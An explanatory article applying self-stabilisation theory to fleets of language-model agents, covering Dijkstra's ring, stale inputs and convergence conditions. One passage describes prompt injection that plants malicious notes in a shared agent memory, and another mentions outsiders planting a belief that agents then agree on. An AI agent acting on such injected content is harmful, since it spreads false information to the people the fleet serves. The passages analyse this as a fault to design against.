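# Self-stabilisation as a model for AI agent fleets with outdated observations

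## Agents with partial and outdated observations

A fleet of AI agents is a set of deployed agents that pass observations or outputs to one another. An AI agent here is a program built around a language model. It reads files, web pages or instruments through software tools, decides what to do, and acts through the same tools. Each agent can observe only part of the environment (the facts outside the agents that their shared picture should describe) and learns about the rest from the others, usually after a delay.

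Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models, in networks where no single machine was in charge. One answer was self-stabilisation. A self-stabilising system returns to correct behaviour from any starting state, with each part taking only local steps. Later work extended the idea to agents that reason from facts and rules. It is less clear how far it extends to agents built on language models, which people now run in groups, some very large.

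### Fleets in 2026

The smallest fleets are coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which let one agent delegate parts of a programming job to helpers that run in parallel. The benefit is modest on ordinary jobs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) found that helpers raised the share of hidden tests a program passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, with larger gains on hard tasks, at up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent.

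Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each worked in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) and on its own branch (a separate line of changes to the project's files), and merged finished work into a common main branch. They also shared a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. An agent's information about the others was therefore only as current as its last check of the files and the database. Martin also reports that the first attempts in an earlier project on the same theorem failed because agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.

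In other fleets, the agents share a memory but not a single job. GitHub (2026) gave its Copilot agents a shared store of facts about each code repository. The coding agent, the reviewing agent and the command-line assistant can all use it. The reviewing agent might record that a version number has to match in three places. Another agent that later edits one of those places finds the note and updates the other two. The agents don't need to run at the same time. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a similar arrangement, in which a memory store appears as a folder in each agent's sandbox and stays in sync across the sessions that share it. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can work on one store at once, some with read-only access.

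Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with a defined request and a defined result, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Peers can also form circular dependencies, which rarely happens with helpers that only answer requests.

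### What an agent holds

Dung, Hanh and Thang, in *Stabilization of Cooperative Information Agents in Unpredictable Environment*, picture an agent as a small database that can reason. It contains information of three kinds:

- An *observation* is a fact the agent has sensed for itself.
- An *input* is a claim the agent has received from another agent.
- A *derived claim* is a claim the agent has concluded from its observations and inputs, by applying its rules.

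The motivating case is internet routing. A router can sense whether its own links work, but it needs its neighbours' estimates to compute its distance to a far-off machine. It then sends out its own estimate, and other agents use this derived claim as input.

The labels record where a claim came from but do not guarantee that it is true. They are useful because each kind of claim can be wrong for different reasons. An observation can be wrong because the sensor is broken or the agent has not looked recently. An input can be wrong because the sender was mistaken, or has since changed its conclusion and the update has not arrived. A derived claim can be wrong because a claim it depends on is wrong or because the rule used to derive it is bad.

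*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as keeping its instructions, tool results and own output in one running text, its context, rather than in separate compartments. Each step adds to the end, so a sentence the agent read off an instrument can appear next to one it inferred an hour ago. Keeping them apart requires provenance, a record of which observations and steps a claim rests on. GitHub's memories include some provenance, since each one cites the lines of code that support it.

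### Two agents and a database

Suppose a company runs two agents. Agent 1 looks after payments. Agent 2 looks after a database, and it alone can read the database's health probe, an automatic test that reports either a fault or no fault. Each tells the other its conclusions, and each new message replaces the last. Agent 1 can see for itself that payments run through this database and not through a backup. Agent 2 can see that the payments service has connections open to the database. Between them they have four rules:

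- Agent 1: if the database is unhealthy and payments run through it, payments are failing.
- Agent 1: if payments are failing, refunds should wait.
- Agent 2: if the probe reports a fault, the database is unhealthy.
- Agent 2: if payments are failing and the payments service has connections open to the database, the database is unhealthy.

With its second rule, agent 2 reasons back from a symptom to its likely cause, as experienced operators routinely do. The example has the same structure as a two-agent system that Dung and colleagues described using only letters, with the payments and the database added for illustration. Once the probe has reported a fault and the agents have sent each other messages, they hold the following.

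| | Agent 1 (payments) | Agent 2 (database) |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Payments run through this database | The probe reports a fault; the payments service has connections open |
| Inputs | The database is unhealthy | Payments are failing |
| Derived claims | Payments are failing; refunds should wait | The database is unhealthy |

Both agents are honest and neither withholds information, but Agent 1 cannot check the database. If Agent 2 stops sending updates, Agent 1 can only continue with the last update it received.

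### Agreement, correctness and time

*Agreement* means that all the agents concerned with a claim take the same view of it. *Correctness* means that their view fits the environment, or more exactly, what an imagined "superagent" with every agent's observations and rules would conclude. People easily confuse the two, perhaps because agreement among careful humans is often decent evidence of correctness.

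A timeline of the example shows how agreement differs from accuracy. Suppose Agent 2 reads the probe every five minutes, starting on the hour, and messages take two minutes to arrive. The database fails at 08:58. Agent 2 detects the fault at 09:00 and concludes that the database is unhealthy, but Agent 1 doesn't receive this information until 09:02. At 09:01 the agents therefore disagree, and only Agent 2 is right. The database recovers at 09:11, just after Agent 2's 09:10 reading, so at 09:12 both agents wrongly agree that it is unhealthy.

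An operator who watched only for disagreement would have worried at 09:01 and relaxed at 09:12. Nor do the two agents amount to two witnesses. Agent 1 has its view of the database from Agent 2, and Agent 2 has its view from one probe, so there is one piece of evidence however many agents repeat it. A thousand more agents that copied the claim would add nothing. (Correctness does bring agreement with it, since agents that all match the same facts match each other. The inference just doesn't run backwards.)

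The 09:15 reading does not clear the error under these rules, because by then Agent 2 has Agent 1's report as a second reason for its claim.

*Convergence in the end* means that every possible run of the system reaches a correct state after finitely many steps, with no guaranteed limit on how many. *Convergence within a known time* adds a deadline, such as five minutes after the last change in the environment. The deadline matters to a customer waiting for a refund, because without one the refund could take months.

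The two promises also differ in how anyone could test them. Checking the agents at noon can neither prove nor disprove that they always converge eventually. If they are wrong, they may still reach the correct state later, and if they are right, another run might have gone differently. A promise to converge within five minutes is easier to disprove, because it is false if the agents' picture is still wrong after six minutes without any change in the environment.

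### Faults, staleness and delay

A *transient fault* is a disturbance that corrupts the state of the system and then stops, such as a restart that wipes Agent 1's inputs or a single garbled message. A *persistent fault* is a source of error that keeps acting, such as a probe stuck on "fault" or an agent that always misreports. Self-stabilisation, as Edsger Dijkstra introduced it in 1974, guarantees recovery after transient faults but not persistent ones. With a stuck probe, the two agents could exchange messages flawlessly and still settle permanently on a false conclusion. The superagent would settle on it too, since it has only the same probe to go by.

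Memory can make transient faults harder to distinguish from persistent ones in practice. Anthropic's documentation warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A successful attack could write malicious content into a memory store, and later sessions would then read it as trusted memory. The attack is over in one session, so it is a transient fault by the definition. But it will look much like a persistent fault to the agents that load the false note every morning, until something rewrites or removes the note. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, makes the general point that retained information turns single-episode problems into long-lived ones.

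Information is *stale* when it was once true or current and nobody has updated it since the environment changed. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. "The database is unhealthy" was right at 09:10 and stale at 09:12. Lyu and colleagues describe how information becomes stale in a language-model agent. A value the agent has read stays in its context, and the agent treats it as current until it reads the value again or receives a correction. In a run they measured on a live cluster of servers, one agent copied the software version of a running service 3.7 seconds before another agent repaired that version. Both agents reported success, but the copy kept the faulty version.

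Ding and colleagues point out that a summary written months ago can also override new evidence because the agent's memory search retrieves the summary more readily. One crude defence is to give stored information an expiry date. According to GitHub's documentation, its system deletes stored facts after 28 days if they have gone unused.

A recent message can carry old information. If Agent 2 tells Agent 1 at 09:14 that the database is unhealthy, based on a reading from 09:10, the claim is already four minutes old. If it then passes through three more agents, it gets older while each message still looks recent. GitHub's design partly addresses this by having an agent check the code a memory cites before relying on the memory. The agent stores the memory again with a new date only after this check, and only if the memory proves useful.

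Two assumptions about communication recur in the theory. *Fair communication* means that an agent that needs a claim never stops receiving it, but the wait between messages has no limit. The gaps could grow from a minute to an hour to a year, so fair communication alone is not enough to calculate a deadline. *Bounded delay* means that the information an agent acts on has a fixed maximum age, such as ten minutes, counted from the observation and not from the last message. Dung and colleagues assume fair communication and, for simplicity, that each message arrives the instant it is sent, so an agent's input ages only while the agent waits for the next message.

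They also assume that agents push information, meaning they send it periodically without being asked. In many language-model fleets, agents pull it instead. Copilot's agents, for example, load the most recent memories when a session starts, and that is when new information reaches them. Whether communication is fair in such a fleet depends on how often agents read as well as how often anyone writes.

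### The question and its conditions

Each agent in a deployed fleet sees part of the environment and hears about the rest late. Results on self-stabilisation and its extensions give conditions under which a system like this will reach a correct shared picture of its environment. Six conditions are relevant to AI agents.

- Repeated communication: agents keep passing on what other agents need, at least in the sense of fair communication.
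- Limits on delay: the information an agent acts on has some maximum age.
- Acyclic and finite dependencies: no claim rests, directly or through other agents, on itself or on an endless chain of claims.
- Monotone rules: once a rule has yielded a conclusion, no further fact makes the agent withdraw it.
- An environment that settles: from some point on, the facts stop changing.
- Agents that apply fixed rules honestly: the same observations and inputs always yield the same conclusions, and each agent reports the conclusions it has in fact reached.

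## Dijkstra's self-stabilising systems

The earliest results concern machines far simpler than AI agents. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, Dijkstra (1974) asked whether a group of machines could recover from any error when no machine can see the state of the whole group. Machines that share a record of the system's state can check it before taking a step that might do damage. Without that record, each machine has only its own state and its neighbours' states. The designs without a shared record that Dijkstra knew of could stay in a bad state forever after an error, and usually did.

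Dijkstra did not know in advance that anything better was possible. His draft of the same work, *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1973), describes many months of alternating between looking for a solution and trying to prove that none existed. The published paper, about two pages long, gives three solutions and omits the proofs.

### Machines, privileges and moves

Dijkstra places a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states, at each point of a connected network. Each machine is directly linked to only a few others, its neighbours. A *privilege* is a condition on a machine's own state and its neighbours' states. When the condition holds, the machine may make a *move* to a new state, which also depends only on its old state and its neighbours' states.

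The machines run at different and unknown speeds. Dijkstra represented this with a "daemon", an imaginary scheduler that repeatedly picks one of the privileges present and lets the machine holding it move. The daemon stands for everything about timing that the designer can't control. In a fleet of AI agents, that would include how long each model takes to respond and when a user starts a session.

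Some states of the whole system count as legitimate. Dijkstra let the designer choose which, subject to four requirements:

1. In every legitimate state, at least one privilege is present, so the system never gets stuck.
2. From a legitimate state, every possible move leads to another legitimate state.
3. Every privilege is present in at least one legitimate state, so no machine is idle except during errors.
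4. From any legitimate state, some sequence of moves leads to any other.

A system is *self-stabilising* if it always has at least one privilege and reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever privileges the daemon picks. Dijkstra set aside the trivial case in which every state is legitimate. A designer could make any system self-stabilising by counting every state as legitimate, so the usefulness of the guarantee depends on which states the designer chooses.

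Later authors usually split the definition into two parts, which Fokkink, Hoepman and Pang call convergence and closure in *A Note on K-State Self-Stabilization in a Ring with K = N*. *Convergence* means that every run reaches a correct state from any starting state. *Closure*, Dijkstra's second requirement, means that the system then stays in correct states unless something disturbs it.

Self-stabilisation applies to faults because it guarantees convergence from any starting state. After a power cut or a garbled write, the machines hold some arbitrary combination of values. The designer treats that combination as a new starting state, from which the system converges to correct behaviour, provided that no further fault occurs before it has recovered. The guarantee covers corrupted values but not damage to the machines' rules.

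### The K-state ring

Dijkstra's first solution arranges N+1 machines in a ring, numbered from 0 to N. Each holds a whole number from 0 to K−1, where K is greater than N. Each machine reads the number of its left-hand neighbour, and machine 0's left-hand neighbour is machine N, which closes the ring. There are two rules:

- Machine 0, the "bottom machine", has a privilege when its number equals machine N's. Its move is to add 1, going back to 0 after K−1.
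- Every other machine has a privilege when its number differs from its left-hand neighbour's. Its move is to copy that neighbour's number.

A state is legitimate when exactly one privilege is present. The privilege works as permission to use something that only one machine may use at a time, such as a printer. Once the system is in a legitimate state, the privilege travels round the ring and each machine gets its turn.

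Suppose four machines (N = 3, K = 4) hold the numbers 2, 0, 2 and 1 after a fault, and the daemon then picks machines 3, 0, 2 and 3 in turn.

| Move | Numbers held by machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Machines with a privilege | Number of privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0, 2, 1) | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Machine 3 copies 2 | (2, 0, 2, 2) | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 | (3, 0, 2, 2) | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Machine 2 copies 0 | (3, 0, 0, 2) | 1, 3 | 2 |
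| Machine 3 copies 0 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

From here only machine 1 can move. It copies the 3, which gives machine 2 the privilege, and so on round the ring.

The ring recovers because the machines keep applying their ordinary rules, which remove surplus privileges. None of the machines detected an error or switched to a repair mode, because each has too little information to do so. In the last two rows, for example, machine 1 reads the same two numbers, 3 and 0, although the ring's state is illegitimate in the first of these rows and legitimate in the second. For the same reason, no machine can announce when the recovery is complete.

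The ring can leave the state (3, 0, 0, 0) but never return to it, so strictly speaking the state fails the fourth requirement. Fokkink and colleagues avoid the problem with a narrower definition, in which either all the numbers are equal or the machines up to some point in the ring are exactly one ahead of the rest. The ring meets this definition three moves later, at (3, 3, 3, 3). Of the 256 possible states of this small ring, 40 have exactly one privilege, and 16 of those form the cycle that the ring then repeats.

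### Why the ring converges

At least one machine always has a privilege. If all the numbers are equal, machine 0 has one. Otherwise, some machine other than machine 0 has a different number from its left-hand neighbour, which gives it a privilege. A move removes the mover's own privilege and can create a new one only at its right-hand neighbour, so the number of privileges never rises. Closure follows because a lone privilege can only pass to the next machine.

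Convergence is a little harder to prove. Machine 0 must keep moving, because the other machines only copy, and they run out of things to copy unless machine 0 supplies a new number. Machines 1 to N hold at most N different numbers. K is greater than N, so at least one number is missing from these machines, and they cannot introduce it by copying one another. Machine 0 counts through all K numbers, so it eventually reaches the missing one and is then the only machine that holds it.

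Machine 0 cannot move again until machine N has the same number. That number can reach machine N only by passing through machines 1, 2 and so on in order. By the time it arrives, every machine in the ring holds it, and only machine 0 has a privilege. In the example, the missing number was 3, and the surplus privileges disappeared before 3 had gone all the way round.

Fokkink and colleagues show that K = N is still enough to guarantee stabilisation in rings of three or more machines when one machine moves at a time. A note in Dijkstra's paper had already said so, but most later authors overlooked it. Fokkink and colleagues also show that K = N−1 is too small. If four machines with only the numbers 0 and 1 start at (0, 1, 0, 1), and machines 3, 2, 1 and 0 move in turn, they reach (1, 0, 1, 0). Repeating those four moves restores the original state, and three machines have a privilege throughout.

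A ring of a thousand machines therefore needs about a thousand different numbers. In another of Dijkstra's solutions, each machine needs only three states, however large the ring, because it can read both neighbours.

### How many steps recovery takes

Ghosh (1990), in *Understanding Self-Stabilization in Distributed Systems Part I*, gave an early, loose upper bound on the worst case for n machines: a constant times Kn² moves. Karine Altisen, Pierre Corbineau and Stéphane Devismes later found the exact figure, in papers of 2021 and 2023. Their proof is part of PADEC, a library of computer-checked proofs about self-stabilising algorithms.

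The proof shows that no run takes longer than the bound and constructs a run that takes exactly that long. Counting the moves in PADEC's worst run gives (3n² − 5n − 2)/2 steps for n machines, when n is at least 4 and K is at least n. That comes to 13 steps for four machines, starting from (0, 2, 1, 0), and 38 for six. K doesn't appear in the formula, so increasing it beyond n does not lengthen the worst case. According to PADEC, a ring of three needs at most 3 steps, and a ring of two is always in a legitimate state.

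For a thousand machines the formula gives a worst case of 1,497,499 steps, which would take about 17 days at one step per second. But the theory doesn't fix the length of a step, and the daemon may wait any amount of time between moves. Even an exact limit on steps therefore gives no deadline unless the time per step is also limited.

### The scheduler

The proof above holds for any order in which the daemon picks machines one at a time. Real machines also move at the same moment, which can break a method that works when they take turns. Suppose two agents hold different answers and each follows the rule "adopt the other's answer". They agree after a single move if one goes first, but if both go at once they swap answers, and they can keep swapping forever. Dijkstra had met a similar problem in a numerical calculation on a ring, which settled when the points adjusted one at a time in a fair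 order but could oscillate when they all adjusted together.

Dijkstra's ring does not have this weakness. In the draft, he removed the central daemon, let each machine adjust in its own time, and added only a switch that stops two neighbours from accessing the same number at once. Machines that are not neighbours cannot interfere with each other. If a machine's left-hand neighbour changes its number while the machine is moving, the effect is the same as if the machine had read the new number from the start or had not moved at all.

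Researchers now call a scheduler *distributed* if it can let several machines move in one step, and *unfair* if it can pass over a machine indefinitely while others are able to move. PADEC's proof covers a scheduler that is both. Unfairness does little harm in the ring because a machine that the scheduler passes over soon blocks the others. The machines to its right run out of new numbers to copy, machine 0 then has to wait for machine N to change, and eventually only the blocking machine can move. A machine that has crashed permanently (a persistent fault) also blocks the others, but the ring then stays stuck.

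Beauquier and Johnen show in *Analyze of randomized self-stabilizing algorithms under non-deterministic scheduler classes* that the same algorithm can be correct under one scheduler and incorrect under another, and conclude that a proof that doesn't define the scheduler is pointless. The same caution seems right for tests of AI agents, since a fleet that reached agreement when its agents took turns may fail to agree when they run in parallel.

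Even Dijkstra's ring has open questions of this kind. In *On the Self-Stabilization of Dijkstra's Asynchronous Token Circulation*, Khoualdia, Cherif and colleagues (2026) translate the ring's possible runs into logical formulas and use a solver to search for loops among illegitimate states, like the one through (0, 1, 0, 1). They also extend the search to restricted schedulers.

### Why the machines cannot all be identical

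Machine 0 follows a different rule from the rest, and Dijkstra called the need for such an exception the crucial observation. If four identical machines in a ring hold the values a, b, a, b, then machines 0 and 2 are in the same state and have neighbours in the same states, so if one has a privilege, the other does too. The daemon can pick machine 0 and then machine 2. They aren't neighbours, so the first move doesn't affect the second, and both end up in the same new state. The daemon can then do the same with machines 1 and 3. Opposite machines still match after each pair of moves, so the ring can never settle into a single privilege.

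The same argument works for any ring whose size is not prime. Ghosh reports that James Burns found a solution with identical machines for rings of prime size. That result depends on machines moving one at a time, because if all the machines start in the same state and always move together, they stay in the same state whatever the size of the ring.

A prime ring size is not enough by itself, either. Ghosh describes a ring of seven identical three-state machines in which two privileges travel in the same direction. They would merge if they met, but the daemon can keep moving them alternately so that they never meet.

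Many AI fleets consist of copies of one model, so the result might look alarming. It applies to machines with the same rules, the same state and no way to tell themselves apart, and most fleets break that symmetry somewhere. In the team that produced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, one agent led and 999 helped. The problem also arises mainly in tasks that single out one member, such as deciding who edits a file. Identical machines can reach agreement without any exception if they follow a suitable rule, such as "adopt the highest number you can read". (Whether the highest number is the right one is another matter.)

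One standard way to break the symmetry is to give each machine a distinct identifier and let, say, the machine with the lowest number act as machine 0. In Dijkstra's ring, machine 0's special role is part of its rule, which a transient fault can't change. But a language-model agent often learns that it is the leader from a sentence in its context. If a fault or a careless summary removes that sentence, or copies it to a second agent, the fleet may have no leader or two leaders, and the proof no longer applies. It would be safer to keep the identifiers in ordinary software that the agents cannot edit.

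The other way is randomness. *On Stabilization in Herman's Algorithm* (2011) analyses a ring of identical processes in which some hold a token, which plays the role of a privilege. At each tick, every process with a token either passes it clockwise or keeps it, with equal probability. Two tokens that land on the same process cancel out. The ring starts with an odd number of tokens, so cancelling in pairs eventually leaves exactly one. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so identical copies tend to diverge without anyone arranging it. But this randomness only breaks the symmetry. Herman's algorithm converges because it also has a rule that removes surplus tokens, and an agent fleet would need an equivalent.

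### Weaker guarantees

Full self-stabilisation is demanding, and researchers have defined several weaker versions.

*Probabilistic stabilisation* means that the system reaches a legitimate state with probability 1. Runs that never get there are possible, as when every coin in Herman's ring comes up the same way forever, but their total probability is zero.

*Weak stabilisation* means that from every state, at least one run leads to a legitimate state. The ring of four machines with only two numbers has this property. If machines 1, 2 and 3 move in that order, skipping any that already match their neighbour, they all end up with machine 0's number. The ring fails to be self-stabilising only because some orders of moves can keep it looping without reaching a legitimate state. If the scheduler picks at random among the machines that can move, an order that leads to a legitimate state eventually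 occurs, so the ring is probabilistically stabilising.

*Pseudo-stabilisation* means that every run behaves correctly from some point on, although there may never be a moment at which further errors are impossible. For example, suppose an agent may never open a file that contains a bad note, but if it does, it acts on the note once and then deletes it. Every run contains at most one error, but an error remains possible for as long as the note is there.

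A demonstration in which a fleet recovers from an error shows only that one run from one starting state ended well. Even weak stabilisation requires such a run from every starting state.

### Messages in transit

Dijkstra's machines read their neighbours' current numbers directly. Machines that exchange messages have only the contents of the last message they received, and other messages may still be in transit, so the state of the system has to include those too. *A Self-stabilizing Token-Based k-out-of-ℓ Exclusion Algorithm*, for example, defines it as the states of all the processors plus the collection of messages in transit. "Any starting state" then covers links that contain arbitrary messages, such as duplicates, leftovers from before a crash and messages that no machine sent.

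The links can also be empty. A fault may leave every machine waiting for a message when none is on the way. If machines send only in reply to a message, no machine will ever send again. At least some machines must therefore send without being prompted, usually on a timer, for as long as the system runs. This is one reason why convergence requires repeated communication.

Leftover messages cause trouble because an old reply can look like a new one. Suppose one machine sends numbered messages and another returns each number as a receipt. The sender resends its current message until the matching receipt arrives, then moves on to the next. After a fault, the link might still contain an old receipt with the same number, and the sender would move on even though its message had never arrived.

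The argument about the missing number solves this problem too. Suppose that the link delivers messages in order and holds at most ten in each direction. Then at most 21 old numbers can be in circulation: ten on the way out, ten on the way back and one in the receiver's memory. If the sender cycles through 22 numbers, it eventually uses one that is in none of those places. A receipt for that number must be genuine, and because messages arrive in order, all the old ones have left the link by the time the receipt comes back. If the link can hold unlimited messages, no fixed set of numbers is large enough.

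In an agent fleet, messages in transit include queued tasks, unread mail and tool results that have not yet arrived. Wiping every agent's memory and restarting the fleet does not return it to a clean state if the task queue still contains last week's messages.

### No outside world

The numbers in Dijkstra's ring do not describe anything outside it. The state (3, 0, 0, 0) is legitimate because exactly one machine has a privilege, and a reader can check this from the four numbers alone. If the numbers were temperature readings, the ring would converge just as reliably, but machine 0's counting would overwrite the readings in the process. A fleet could still use the ring for its original purpose, for instance to let one agent at a time edit a shared file, but the ring would not guarantee that the edits were true.

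The ring also never stops, since its purpose is to keep a permission moving, but some other self-stabilising algorithms do. *Revisited Convergence of Dolev et al BFS Spanning Tree Algorithm* (2025) gives the usual definition of a *silent* algorithm as one in which every run ends in a state where no machine can move. The designer can then take those final states as the legitimate ones. A silent algorithm is closer to what a fleet needs if its environment has settled, because once the agents' shared view of that environment is correct, none of them should have a reason to change it.

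But agents can also settle on a false belief, as the two agents in the payments example did at 09:12. If a designer had defined the legitimate states as those in which the two agents agree, this state would have been legitimate, and closure would have helped to keep the agents in it. The definition can exclude this state only if it refers to the database as well as to the agents' beliefs about it. Dung and colleagues added this when they extended the theory to agents that reason about an environment.

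## Agents modelled as deductive databases

Dijkstra left the choice of legitimate states to the designer. In their 2006 model, Dung and colleagues made one choice for a whole class of systems by defining a state as legitimate when the agents have correct information about their environment. To make this definition exact, they had to specify what an agent can sense, how it draws conclusions, how it informs others, and which conclusions count as correct.

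### What an agent consists of

A deductive database stores facts together with rules for deriving further facts. Dung and colleagues treat an agent as a deductive database with three parts: its observations, its inputs and its rules. Their formal definition specifies an agent by four things:

- the environment facts it can sense
- the claims it needs from other agents
- its rules
- its initial state

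At any moment, the agent's state consists of its set of current observations and its set of current inputs. Derived claims aren't part of the state, because the agent can always recompute them. In the payments example, Agent 1 can sense whether payments run through the database, needs "the database is unhealthy" from Agent 2, and has two rules.

A claim can't be both an observation and an input for the same agent, and no rule may have an environment fact or one of the agent's own inputs as its conclusion. An agent in this model therefore can't use reasoning to override its own sensor readings, whereas a language-model agent can, for instance by reading a log that shows no errors and inferring that an error must have occurred anyway.

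### Stable models

A rule may contain the word "not". Suppose Agent 1 has the rule "if payments are not failing, refunds can go out". Nobody sends Agent 1 the message "payments are not failing", so "not" has to mean that Agent 1 cannot derive "payments are failing". What Agent 1 can derive then depends on what it can't derive, which looks circular.

Dung and colleagues use a solution that Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced in 1988, the *stable model*. It works by guessing and checking:

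1. Guess the full set of claims that hold.
2. Delete every rule that requires "not X" for some X in the guess.
3. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, since the guess satisfies them.
4. Starting from the facts alone, derive everything that the remaining rules yield.
5. If the result is exactly the guess, the guess is a stable model.

Suppose Agent 1 observes that payments run through the database and receives the input that the database is unhealthy. One guess is that both claims hold and payments are failing. Step 2 deletes the refund rule, and the remaining rules yield exactly these three claims, so the guess is a stable model. A second guess replaces "payments are failing" with "refunds can go out". Step 2 now keeps the refund rule, which yields "refunds can go out", but the other rule still yields "payments are failing". That claim isn't in the second guess, so this guess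 is not a stable model.

Some sets of rules have more than one stable model. For example, {p} and {q} are both stable models of the pair "p if not q" and "q if not p". The single rule "p if not p" has no stable model. The pair "p if q" and "q if p" has exactly one, the empty set, because step 4 starts from the facts and neither claim can be derived without the other. Claims supported only by each other therefore don't hold in a stable model.

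Dung and colleagues require each agent's own rules to be *acyclic*, meaning that no chain of dependencies can go on forever, either by returning to an earlier claim or by continually reaching new ones. Acyclic rules have exactly one stable model, so each agent has one set of conclusions at every moment.

### How the system changes

The system changes in two ways. In an *environment transition*, some facts change, and every agent that can sense them updates its observations at once. Inputs stay as they were. In a *communication transition*, one agent informs another, and the receiver updates its inputs as follows:

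new inputs = (old inputs − D) ∪ S

Here D is the set of claims that the receiver needs and the sender can supply, and S is the subset of D that the sender currently holds. The receiver first deletes every claim in D from its database, then adds those in S. If Agent 2 sends a message that doesn't include "the database is unhealthy", Agent 1 drops that claim. One complete message is enough to remove a corrupted input, whatever caused the corruption. A language model's context has no built-in step that deletes old claims before adding new ones.

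An agent changes an observation only when the observed fact changes, and the model assumes that observations always match the environment. If a fault corrupted an observation, nothing in the model would repair it until the fact next changed. A real agent would have to reread its sensor from time to time.

A *run* is an infinite sequence of these transitions that meets two requirements. First, communication is fair, meaning that whenever one agent needs claims from another, the other sends them infinitely often. Second, the environment eventually stops changing for good, which many real environments never do.

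### The superagent

The superagent can sense everything that any agent can sense, and its rules are all the agents' rules combined. It needs no inputs, because Dung and colleagues require that for each claim an agent needs, some other agent can sense or derive it. Its stable model defines the correct picture. The superagent differs from the fleet only in having no communication problems, so a bad rule makes it wrong about the world too.

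A run *converges* on a claim if, from some point on, either all the agents concerned with the claim hold it or none of them do. An agent is concerned with a claim if it senses, derives or receives it. Agents can converge and still be wrong. AIhub's *How can we characterize consensus in a network of agents* (2026) describes a model in which all agents reach the same final belief after finitely many steps, provided that information can travel from every agent to every other. This holds for any order of communication, even if the agents revise their beliefs by different policies. The same line of research studied how an outsider could plant a chosen belief by influencing selected agents. A guarantee of consensus does not prevent the fleet from agreeing on the planted belief.

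Dung and colleagues therefore include the superagent in their definitions:

- A system is *weakly stabilising* if every run converges on every claim, and the claims that the agents end up holding form a stable model of the superagent in the final environment.
- A system is *stabilising* if, in addition, every run reaches a point after which no agent's conclusions change at all.

Under weak stabilisation, each claim eventually settles, but different claims can settle at different times. If there are finitely many claims, the whole system stops changing once the last one settles, but with infinitely many there may be no last one, so the system may never stop changing.

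### Conditions on dependencies

Whether a system stabilises depends on which claims rest on which others. Dung and colleagues represent these dependencies in an I/O graph, which has an arrow from each claim to every claim that appears in the conditions of a rule for it, including conditions with "not". The graph contains only the claims that some agent needs as an input and everything those claims rest on. It leaves out claims that an agent derives purely for its own use, since an error there can't spread.

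They define three properties:

- *IO-acyclic*: no path in the I/O graph goes on forever.
- *Bounded*: each claim has only finitely many rules that conclude it. A rule with a variable counts once for every value of the variable, so "if agent x has not replied, the job is unfinished" is a thousand rules in a fleet of a thousand.
- *IO-finite*: the I/O graph contains finitely many claims.

Their two positive results are that IO-acyclic and bounded systems are weakly stabilising, and that IO-acyclic and IO-finite systems are stabilising.

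The arrows connect claims, not agents, so two agents can keep informing each other forever without breaking the condition, as long as no claim ends up depending on itself. The payments example breaks it because "the database is unhealthy" and "payments are failing" each depend on the other. Without Agent 2's rule for inferring the cause from the symptom, the example would be IO-acyclic.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a fleet with circular dependencies loses the guarantee but won't necessarily fail. Suppose one agent has the rule "a if b and c", another has "b if a and not c", and both can sense c. The claims a and b depend on each other, so the system isn't IO-acyclic. But c always blocks one of the two rules, so both claims end up false, which is correct.

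### Why correct claims spread level by level

The proof of weak stabilisation uses the *height* of a claim, which is the length of the longest path of arrows leading down from it. An observation has height 0, and a claim that rests only on observations has height 1.

Both conditions are needed to give every claim a finite height. IO-acyclicity ensures that no path is endless, even in the superagent's full set of rules. Each agent's own rules are acyclic, so an endless path would have to leave an agent through one of its inputs, and everything from there on is in the I/O graph. But a claim could still have paths of length 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with no longest one. Boundedness rules this out. If each claim has finitely many arrows and no path is endless, only finitely many claims lie below it, by König's lemma, so one of its paths is the longest.

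The proof then shows, one height at a time, that for every claim there is a moment after which all the agents concerned are always right about it.

A claim of height 0 is either an environment fact or the conclusion of a rule with no conditions. Agents that sense the fact are right about it as soon as the environment settles, and agents with the unconditional rule are always right. An agent that needs the claim as an input becomes right when the next message arrives, because the sender is already right. Later messages contain the same answer.

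Suppose the result holds for every claim of height m or less, and take a claim of height m + 1. Some agent must derive this claim, since environment facts have height 0. The conditions of the rules for deriving it contain finitely many claims, all of height m or less, so from some moment on all of them are right. The agent then has the same relevant information as the superagent and applies the same rules, so it reaches the same answer. Agents that need the claim as an input get it right from the next message onward.

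This argument also covers rules that contain "not". An agent may apply "not X" while X is still missing and draw a false conclusion. But X has a lower height than the conclusion, so X settles first and the agent then corrects itself.

Suppose Agent 2 drops its backward rule and a third agent, which answers customers, joins the fleet. Agent 3 needs Agent 1's claim that refunds should wait to conclude that customers should expect a delay. The claims now form a chain: the probe's fault (height 0), the unhealthy database (1), the failing payments (2), the waiting refunds (3) and the warning to customers (4). When the probe changes to "no fault", all three agents still hold that there is a problem.

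| Event | Agent 2 (database) | Agent 1 (payments) | Agent 3 (customers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe changes to "no fault" | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Agent 1 informs Agent 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Agent 2 informs Agent 1 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Agent 1 informs Agent 3 again | Right | Right | Right |

Agent 1's early message repeated a stale claim, but it did no lasting harm, because Agent 1 had to send again anyway.

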